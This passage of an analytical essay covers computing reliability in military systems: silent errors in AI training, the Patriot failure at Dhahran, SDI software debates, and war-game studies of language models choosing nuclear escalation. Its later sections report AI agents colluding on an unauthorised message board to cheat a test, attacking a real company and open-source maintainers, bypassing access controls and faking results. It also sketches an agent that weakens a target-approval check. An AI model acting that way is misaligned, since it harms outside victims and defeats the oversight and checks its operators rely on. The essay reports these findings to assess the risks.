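The wrong number then spreads. In the heat calculation, each patch passes its temperatures to its neighbours at every step, so after 1,000 steps one error can affect cells 1,000 places away. Checkpoints don't help if nobody knows when the error began, because every copy saved since then contains it.

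On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. This count excludes any errors that went unnoticed. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers, out of the model's two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

Smaller errors can also matter. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service because they computed wrongly, and on healthy machines under otherwise identical conditions. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but some models ended up with different final settings. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the size of an error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. The effects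 of some large errors fade as training continues, while others push later updates in the wrong direction and do lasting damage.

Operators can look for sudden changes in how well the model is learning. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 hidden ones in three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Its software looks for a fivefold jump in certain measurements, so it detects an error only after the error has affected the training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update could largely undo the damage. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), less than a thousandth as many as Meta's.

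A more reliable check is to run the same calculation on different machines and compare the results. Meta built a tool that does this with a short training run, with every source of randomness switched off, and identifies servers whose results differ from the rest. Checking a whole job this way would double the computing it requires. It would also miss mistakes in the program, since both machines would run the same program.

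Operators also have an incentive not to investigate failures closely, because restarting a job is quick and often the right choice. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures, according to *Leto* (2026). But if a machine has a fault that sometimes produces wrong numbers, restarting puts it back into use.

For a weapons laboratory, the danger is a wrong result that looks plausible, because it can't set off a warhead to find out.

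### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriot interceptor missiles was protecting the nearby air base, but it did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. Engineers had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected a battery to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place, ran for days and faced missiles travelling at about 3,750 miles an hour.

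When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then examined only a small area around that point, called the range gate, and treated any object that appeared there as a Scud.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth has an endless string of digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer could keep only 24 bits. Its value for one tenth was therefore too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second:

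3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

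The computer needed only the time between two detections, so the clock error would have cancelled out if it had been the same in both times. But programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software and not in others, as Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in SIAM News in 1992. This partial repair contributed to the failure, because the computer was subtracting two times with different errors.

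The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows steadily with time, so the Army could have calculated by simple multiplication that after about 20 hours the shift would reach 50%, the point at which Patriot loses its target. Nobody at the Army's Patriot office did so, because officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long.

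The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

GAO says that the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape carrying it reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates could be correct, since the tape still had to cross the country to Dhahran.

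GAO's explanation is reliable because its staff checked the Army's findings against the program. It is less certain that a working clock would have saved the barracks, because a separate GAO review that year found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's Gulf War engagements.

Better testing could have found this fault, and the Army added an endurance test afterwards. But testers can only test for conditions they think of, and nobody had expected a battery to stay switched on for four days. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes wider problems with defence software, including requirements that were vague or kept changing. Some projects had tested their software against inaccurate models or had never tested the whole system together.

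### Parnas's objection to missile defence

Patriot's programmers changed its software six times during the conflict as they learned how Scuds behaved. The programmers of a defence against a nuclear attack would have no opportunity to revise its software as they learned.

In March 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to use satellites and ground stations to detect missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target. An early official study estimated that the system would need 10 million lines of code, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Adams.

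David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, joined the panel advising on SDI's computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent in eight essays explaining why nobody could trust the software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) did not argue that missile defence was wrong in principle, and Parnas had no objection to working for the military.

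Software is harder to predict from a few tests than most other engineered systems. A slightly heavier load usually makes a bridge bend slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can predict what happens between them. In software, changing a single bit can send a program down a completely different path. Testing every possible state is also impractical. Two 24-bit numbers have about 280 trillion possible combinations, which would take nearly nine years to test at a million a second. Testing every combination of three such numbers at that rate would take about 150 million years.

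Programmers deal with this by trial and error. They release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough, and users find more. Parnas recalled that programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to repair software, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls. SDI's software would have to work in its first real battle, which might be over in half an hour. It would face decoys and tactics that the Soviet Union could keep secret until then.

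Repairs are risky even in peacetime. Adams cites estimates that correcting one error has a 5% to 50% chance of introducing another. Removing 100 errors would therefore take about 105 corrections at 5% and about 200 at 50%.

Parnas did not think mathematical proof could replace testing. Researchers had proved some small programs correct, but all those he had seen were well under 500 lines. More importantly, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

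Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group founded in California in the early 1980s, had already made a similar objection to DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued in 1984 that AI systems, like other computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not foresee. They thought this ruled out using AI for decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also worried that the programme would give politicians and the public a false sense of security.

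In a 1985 paper, *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith used the 1960 alarm at Thule to explain why a computer can surprise its builders. A program relies on a simplified model of the world. Its builders can prove that the program fits the model, but not that the model fits the world. The computer at Thule worked as designed, and it raised a false alarm because its designers had left the moon out of their model of the sky.

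John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed with both Parnas and CPSR. He wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Later work partly supports him. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. That is far beyond the programs Parnas had seen, though still tiny compared with 10 million lines. But verification would not solve the problem Smith raised, because the specification would still have to describe Soviet decoys that no American had seen.

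### Would a decentralised design have helped?

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its answer, *Summer Study 1985*, in December 1985. The panel agreed with much of what he said. It accepted that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system short of a war, and that no new programming method would solve this. It also judged that SDI's contractors were wrong to design the sensors and weapons first and leave the software until later.

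The panel proposed simplifying the software's task by dividing SDI's satellites into battle groups that could each fight on their own, instead of having one system coordinate every shot. Groups would send short summaries upwards and receive general orders from above. If two groups sometimes fired at the same missile, the waste would be tolerable. The panel's simulations suggested that satellites choosing their own targets during the launch phase would need only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system.

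In return, engineers could test one group at a time. The United States has never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, but it can test them individually and estimate how many would work, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The panel wanted battle groups to be similarly independent. A software error would then disable one group rather than all, and groups from different suppliers would be less likely to have the same error.

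SDI's supporters made a similar case. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued that critics wrongly assumed a single program in a central command post would run the system.

The panel's argument depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and each has a 90% chance of working. If their failures are unrelated, at least 80 will almost always work. But if there is also a 5% chance that every group misidentifies the same new decoy, the whole defence has a 5% chance of failing. Testing each group against the old decoys would not reveal this risk.

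An enemy would look for this kind of shared weakness. Parnas had written that software could survive partial failures only if engineers could predict them from experience, the failures were rare and unrelated, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. The panel's design would provide spare capacity and make some failures less related, but it could do much less about unexpected enemy actions or deadlines measured in seconds.

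The panel also admitted that part of the battle still needed coordination. While warheads and decoys coast through space, a defence has to use information from a large area to decide which ones to shoot, so that too many don't arrive in one place. The panel wrote that the software for this would be hard to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulations. But a simulation contains its builders' assumptions about the enemy, so it has the same problem that Smith described.

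The two sides also had different standards for success. Adams notes that Parnas judged SDI by Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, while the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, thought any progress towards missile defence would be a major achievement. The panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. When Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, attacked the panel's report, Cohen and Seitz replied in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that the report was technical and was never meant to propose national policy.

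The panel was right that a decentralised design would be easier to build and test. Such a design would probably be good enough for a defence that only had to stop some missiles. But the panel's argument doesn't refute Parnas's claim about the defence Reagan had promised, because a nearly perfect defence can't tolerate even a small chance of every group making the same mistake.

### Normal accidents and their critics

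The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents result from how a system's parts fit together. Scott Sagan later applied this theory to the NORAD alarms.

Perrow looked at two properties. A system has complex interactions if a fault in one part can affect others in ways its operators can't easily see or predict. On a factory assembly line, by contrast, a jam is visible where it happens and mostly affects the next machine. A system is tightly coupled if a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Universities have complex interactions but are loosely coupled, so staff can usually take a few days to fix a mix-up over exam dates.

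Perrow argued that if a system has both properties, small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread too fast for anyone to stop. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

Adding safety devices doesn't always help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. The false missile counts of June 1980 travelled in test messages that NORAD sent to check that its lines were working. Connecting more users can have unexpected effects too. Adams describes a military command network that handled messages well in routine use but slowed badly when an exercise connected more regional centres.

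Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires them to immediately follow a plan made in advance. He thought no organisation could do both well.

Researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow. From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with surprisingly few accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land on a crowded deck beside fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are very young and soon move on. By Perrow's reasoning, serious accidents on carriers should be common.

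The researchers found that orders in these organisations came down through the ranks in quiet periods, but in busy periods authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior sailors could stop a landing. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the deck, and aircraft in the air had to divert to land bases while the crew searched for it. The next day, his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

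Research on computing gives some support to this view. Kuhn (1997) studied failures in the US public telephone network, a very large distributed computer system, and concluded that human intervention was one key to its reliability.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, and people can disagree about whether a system is complex or tightly coupled. It also doesn't fit every failure. At Dhahran, one simple error grew steadily and predictably for 100 hours. Better communication would have prevented the disaster, as the Berkeley researchers might have expected, because users could have restarted the computer every few hours if the Patriot office had told them to.

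Carrier crews land aircraft constantly, see the results at once and can correct small mistakes before they become large ones. Nuclear warning officers practise on false alarms and exercises but have never handled a real attack. The Berkeley findings are therefore a good guide to running a supercomputer centre, where something breaks every few hours, but a much weaker guide to a system that has to work the first time in a war.

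### Why a trained model has no full specification

A programmer could find the Patriot clock error by reading the code. The software specified a calculation, and the computer did it with a slightly wrong number. A trained AI model has no comparable line of code for recognizing a missile launcher.

Developers start with a large set of examples, such as images (x) with the correct labels (y). The model, f, contains billions of adjustable numbers, or weights (w). Training repeatedly changes the weights to make the average error on the examples as small as possible:

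minimise (1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

This formula specifies the training, but not what the model should do with an image that isn't in the training set. Developers test the model on images they have held back, but these usually come from the same sources as the training images. Many different sets of weights can do equally well on both the training and test images. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training could get the same test score but behave differently under new conditions.

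An engineer can inspect every weight in a model and still understand little about how it will behave. Researchers can prove some limited properties, for example that small changes to an image won't change the label the model gives it. But nobody can prove that a model recognises missile launchers, because nobody can fully define what one looks like in every kind of light, weather and camouflage.

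Parnas had a related complaint about the AI of his day. Programmers wrote rules of thumb and added another whenever they found a case the old ones did not cover, and he found the resulting programs "poorly understood and hard to predict". Training a model automates this trial and error on a vast scale.

However, the missing specification is also why trained models are useful. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for recognising objects in photographs, with poor results. Training on examples works far better. Parnas asked whether even people could reliably tell warheads from decoys. With enough good examples, a model might learn to do it without anyone knowing how. But in war, an enemy will try to present something that is not among the examples.

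A model can also meet its stated goal in a way that nobody intended. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They made points the goal because they expected points to go with winning. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players. Similar behaviour has appeared in tests of current models.

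A missile warning model would have the same problem. Suppose developers train it to be right on as many days as possible, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a day, as in the earlier example. A model that never raises the alarm would be right on 99.999% of days, but it would miss every attack.

The developers could respond by making a missed attack count for more than a false alarm. If it counts a million times as much, the model scores best by raising the alarm whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at more than about one in a million. On an ordinary day with no information from the sensors, the chance is already ten times that, so the alarm would sound. A sensible setting lies somewhere between these extremes, but choosing it means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. No training data can settle that, and there are no records of real nuclear attacks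 to check the result against.

### What centralising changes

Centralising computing makes some of these problems easier to handle. A job spread over 100,000 GPUs stops much more often than one on 1,000, but its owner can afford spare machines, automatic repairs and engineers who spend days looking for a few bad numbers. Silent errors are especially hard to find on a small cluster because there are few other machines to compare with.

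Connecting weapons to a central office also speeds up the repair of known faults. An office connected to every Patriot battery could have seen which ones had been running too long and sent the correction over a network instead of flying out a tape, although a bad correction would spread just as fast.

The first warning of a previously unknown fault in the Patriot missile system came from Israel, which ran its own batteries and used data recorders. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. If they had also controlled the Israeli batteries, there might have been no warning.

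Specifications tend to get harder to write as a system takes in more users and equipment. Ten subsystems have 45 pairs that could affect each other, and 100 have 4,950. The Eastport design reduces this number by restricting which parts communicate. Meta did something similar within a single cluster, so a large machine need not be tightly coupled throughout. But this approach only works for tasks that can be divided, and giving a commander one complete picture of a battle is a task that can't be fully divided.

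If the armed forces share one trained model, they can spend far more on testing it, but its flaws then affect every command. Using several models protects against this only if their developers used different data and methods.

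## How do current AI models behave when given military decisions?

Researchers test models by giving them invented crises and recording their choices, because nobody can write down what a trained model should do in every crisis. Most of these tests use language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. The models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform are also language models.

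Critics of military AI often combine three claims, that models escalate conflicts, exceed their instructions, and are unreliable under new conditions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can have one of these faults without the others. A model that launches missiles because it was told to win at any cost has escalated without exceeding its instructions. An agent that breaks into a computer outside its task has exceeded its instructions, even if it hasn't escalated a conflict. A model that usually advises restraint is still unreliable if rewording the question changes its advice.

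### The war games of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, each controlled by a copy of the same model. Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented one day. On every turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences to the nations before their next turn. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no conflict.

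The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in the games that began peacefully. Nations tended to build up their forces in response to each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1.

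Rivera's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with language models. More than 100 national security experts played a two-move crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams of players. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear.

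The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's decisions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the simulations could not reproduce the effect of a player's background and preferences. These results are better evidence that models are a poor substitute for a group of experts than that models are always more aggressive.

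### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In the most widely reported experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). One country had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

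A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's statements and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move publicly and chose its actual move privately. The two did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both moves at the same time and adjusted each side's territory and forces.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. To imitate accidents, the program replaced 5% to 15% of nuclear-level moves with an option up to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

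Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or above | Threat to strike cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

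All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident program caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's already extreme moves.

The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower than 95%. That figure seems to count any game in which a side reached level 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher. But the options at levels 850 and 950 are threats, so a side could reach them without firing a nuclear weapon.

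Nuclear threats rarely worked, as the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times.

GPT-5.2 also escalated to the level of a limited nuclear strike far more often when there was a deadline. It did so in one of six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides of the game it played against itself) and in all eight with one. Payne suggests that safety training taught the model a strong preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome.

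The deadline may not be the cause, though, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that made the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a big enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A side that conceded lost territory and gained nothing. The absence of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", is much less surprising under these rules.

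### A single decision, asked thousands of times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more data. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, to recommend what a government should do in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. About half the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's place and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

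In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none. Recommendations to threaten it were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

These results look far milder than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independent of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

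1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

A rate that looks very low for a single piece of advice can therefore become substantial over a long crisis. Payne's game rewarded severe moves, which could explain much of the remaining difference.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so it is unclear whether threatening nuclear force 8% to 22% of the time is high. Models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea (31%) and least often for the United States (10%). Some of this variation may reflect real differences in policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

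### Does the model escalate, or does the game?

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Livermore laboratory, expected the same escalation when they ran their own game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they report that the two sides avoided war, and did so again when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

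They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

Another possible cause is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and say much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

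The game can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to a threat to strike cities. Payne also found that each model kept its characteristic behaviour when it swapped sides between games.

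Many people object that a model in a game is only playing a role, with nothing at stake, and there is good evidence for this. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but they all answered when he presented the same decision as a move in a board game. But models also escalated when Rivera and colleagues told them that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation. Human players in war games also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that such games bias people towards action too.

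Giving models a fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. In the arms control cases, they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. A model that seemed to reject arms control may therefore only have lacked a suitable option. But most of the alternatives models proposed were close to an option already on the list. Fixed lists also resemble real practice, since military staffs give commanders a short list of options to compare.

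Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models teach us about models but very little about how human leaders would act. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. He, like Jensen and colleagues, replies that models may still write the assessments and options that leaders see. That is a good reason to study the models' advice, but a game in which the model's choice takes effect at once tests that advice only indirectly.

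There is strong evidence that current models will choose nuclear threats and strikes in games that reward doing so. The evidence that some models lean towards escalation without such a reward is moderate, because it rests mainly on Rivera's tests of now-outdated models and on the threats that Jensen and colleagues counted. The evidence that models escalate more than human experts would is weak, because only Lamparth and colleagues compared the two directly and their results were mixed.

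### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25% of questions. Gemini was the most consistent, with 72%, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

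Part of this variation comes from a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. Turning it down makes the model give the same answer more often, but this hides the model's uncertainty without making the answer any better. A small change in the question could also still change the answer.

Touchent tested one such change by varying the language. He had nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons on whether to launch them against an opponent that had none and could not retaliate. Launching always won the game. In the instructions, he told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, but he did not mention civilians or ethics. He ran each of three versions 30 times per model in each of four languages (English, Japanese, French and Portuguese), for a total of 3,240 runs.

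The table shows how often some of the models launched in English and in Japanese when their side was already winning and didn't need to.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |

The high launch rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, since the game offered victory at no risk. The changes between languages are more informative. No language was safest for every model: translating the question into Japanese made Sonnet and Gemini Pro far more restrained, while French stopped Sonnet from launching but raised Gemini Pro's launch rate to 100%.

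An even smaller change had a larger effect. Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it, in English, to write out all its analysis in English. When Touchent asked the same question in English but told Sonnet to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. A military user could easily ask for a full written analysis, expecting it to make the advice more careful.

Models may also repeat history when the situation has changed. In Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This evidence is anecdotal, but the fault is serious for crisis planning because the next crisis may resemble a famous one yet differ in an important detail.

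The evidence for unreliability is the strongest of the three, because several teams have found it with different models and methods, and it doesn't depend on agreeing which answer was right. They have shown that models' answers change with the wording and language of the question, and also vary by chance. How models cope with unfamiliar military conditions, such as a failing sensor or an unknown decoy, is much less well tested.

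### What a better test would measure

League and Dawson propose to find the source of escalation with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. They would vary whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether the game gives players a goal or lets them set their own, which makes four versions of the game. A few hundred runs would allow about 100 per version, enough to estimate the rate of nuclear use to within roughly ten percentage points.

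Repeating a game cannot reveal a bias that is present in every run, so the model's answers have to be compared with something outside the model. Jensen and colleagues want to put the same questions to enough experts to show how much experts disagree with one another.

The most important measure of a decision-support model is whether its advice improves people's decisions. To test this, officers could work through the same cases with and without the model, including some false alarms. In a false alarm like that of June 1980, the test would check whether the model recommended looking at the sensors' direct data before it discussed any response. The test would also have to use the complete system that the officers would have in practice, because its instructions, documents and software tools can change how the model behaves.

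Testers would have to repeat all this for each new model. None of the experiments described here includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The best evidence that models go beyond their instructions comes from outside war games. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own closed environment. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

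*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used the message board to coordinate the attack over several days. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat throughout the test, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their later attempts to make the scoring system accept the cheating. The attack resembles the boat race, but it was larger in scale and had a victim outside the test. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the activity to be malicious.

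The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact their report. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI itself published a report on how its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the basic facts are not in doubt.

Other developers' models have behaved similarly. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the targets included real people and organisations. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

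The institute named unclear instructions as a possible contributing cause. OpenAI says that the institute's agents were told which networks they were allowed to attack, but not exactly how they could use the internet. A human contractor would probably have understood that strangers' computers were off limits. Still, an agent that fills a gap in its orders in a harmful way is a somewhat different problem from one that ignores a clear order.

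In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in a simulation that put no real system at risk. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim through software that the victim gets from others. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software.

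A different simulation, which Socket also describes, gave the opposite ranking. It produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's warnings included cases of getting round a safeguard or bypassing access controls. Both results can be true, because some tasks give an agent far more reason and opportunity to attack something than others, but neither can simply be applied to a military system.

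METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not an isolated incident, but nobody can calculate how often such things happen without knowing how many tasks went well. In military simulations, Xu and colleagues found that some models launched a nuclear strike even though a superior had forbidden it.

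There is strong evidence, including attacks on real targets, that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. How often they do so is poorly established, and there is no public record of it happening in a military system.

### Many agents on shared machines

Armed forces are preparing to run large numbers of agents. The new supercomputers at Los Alamos are meant to run them alongside simulations, and the AI Arsenal would put many commands' work on shared machines. If one task in 1,600 led to a serious warning, a headquarters whose agents completed 10,000 tasks a day would have about six serious warnings to handle daily.

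That estimate treats each warning as a separate event. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the same attack within days because they were similar and had found a way to share what they learned. Replacing a thousand soldiers with a thousand copies of one model would remove the people who would probably object to a harmful plan or report it. If one copy is inclined to take a harmful shortcut, many of the others probably will be too, and a shared machine can give them a way to spread it to each other.

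Military networks have some protection against this. Many have no connection to the internet, and administrators can limit what each agent may read or change, record every message between agents, and keep a way to stop them all at once. But OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Strict separation also prevents agents from dividing up a large job, because they can't communicate.

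An agent can do damage without leaving its network. Suppose that agents prepare files on possible targets, and a program rejects any file with too little evidence. If the agents' task is to get as many files accepted as possible, one of them might weaken the program's test instead of finding better evidence, and share the method with the others. The commander would see more approved targets, with no indication on her screen that approval now required less evidence.

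## Does a human who makes the final decision remain in control?

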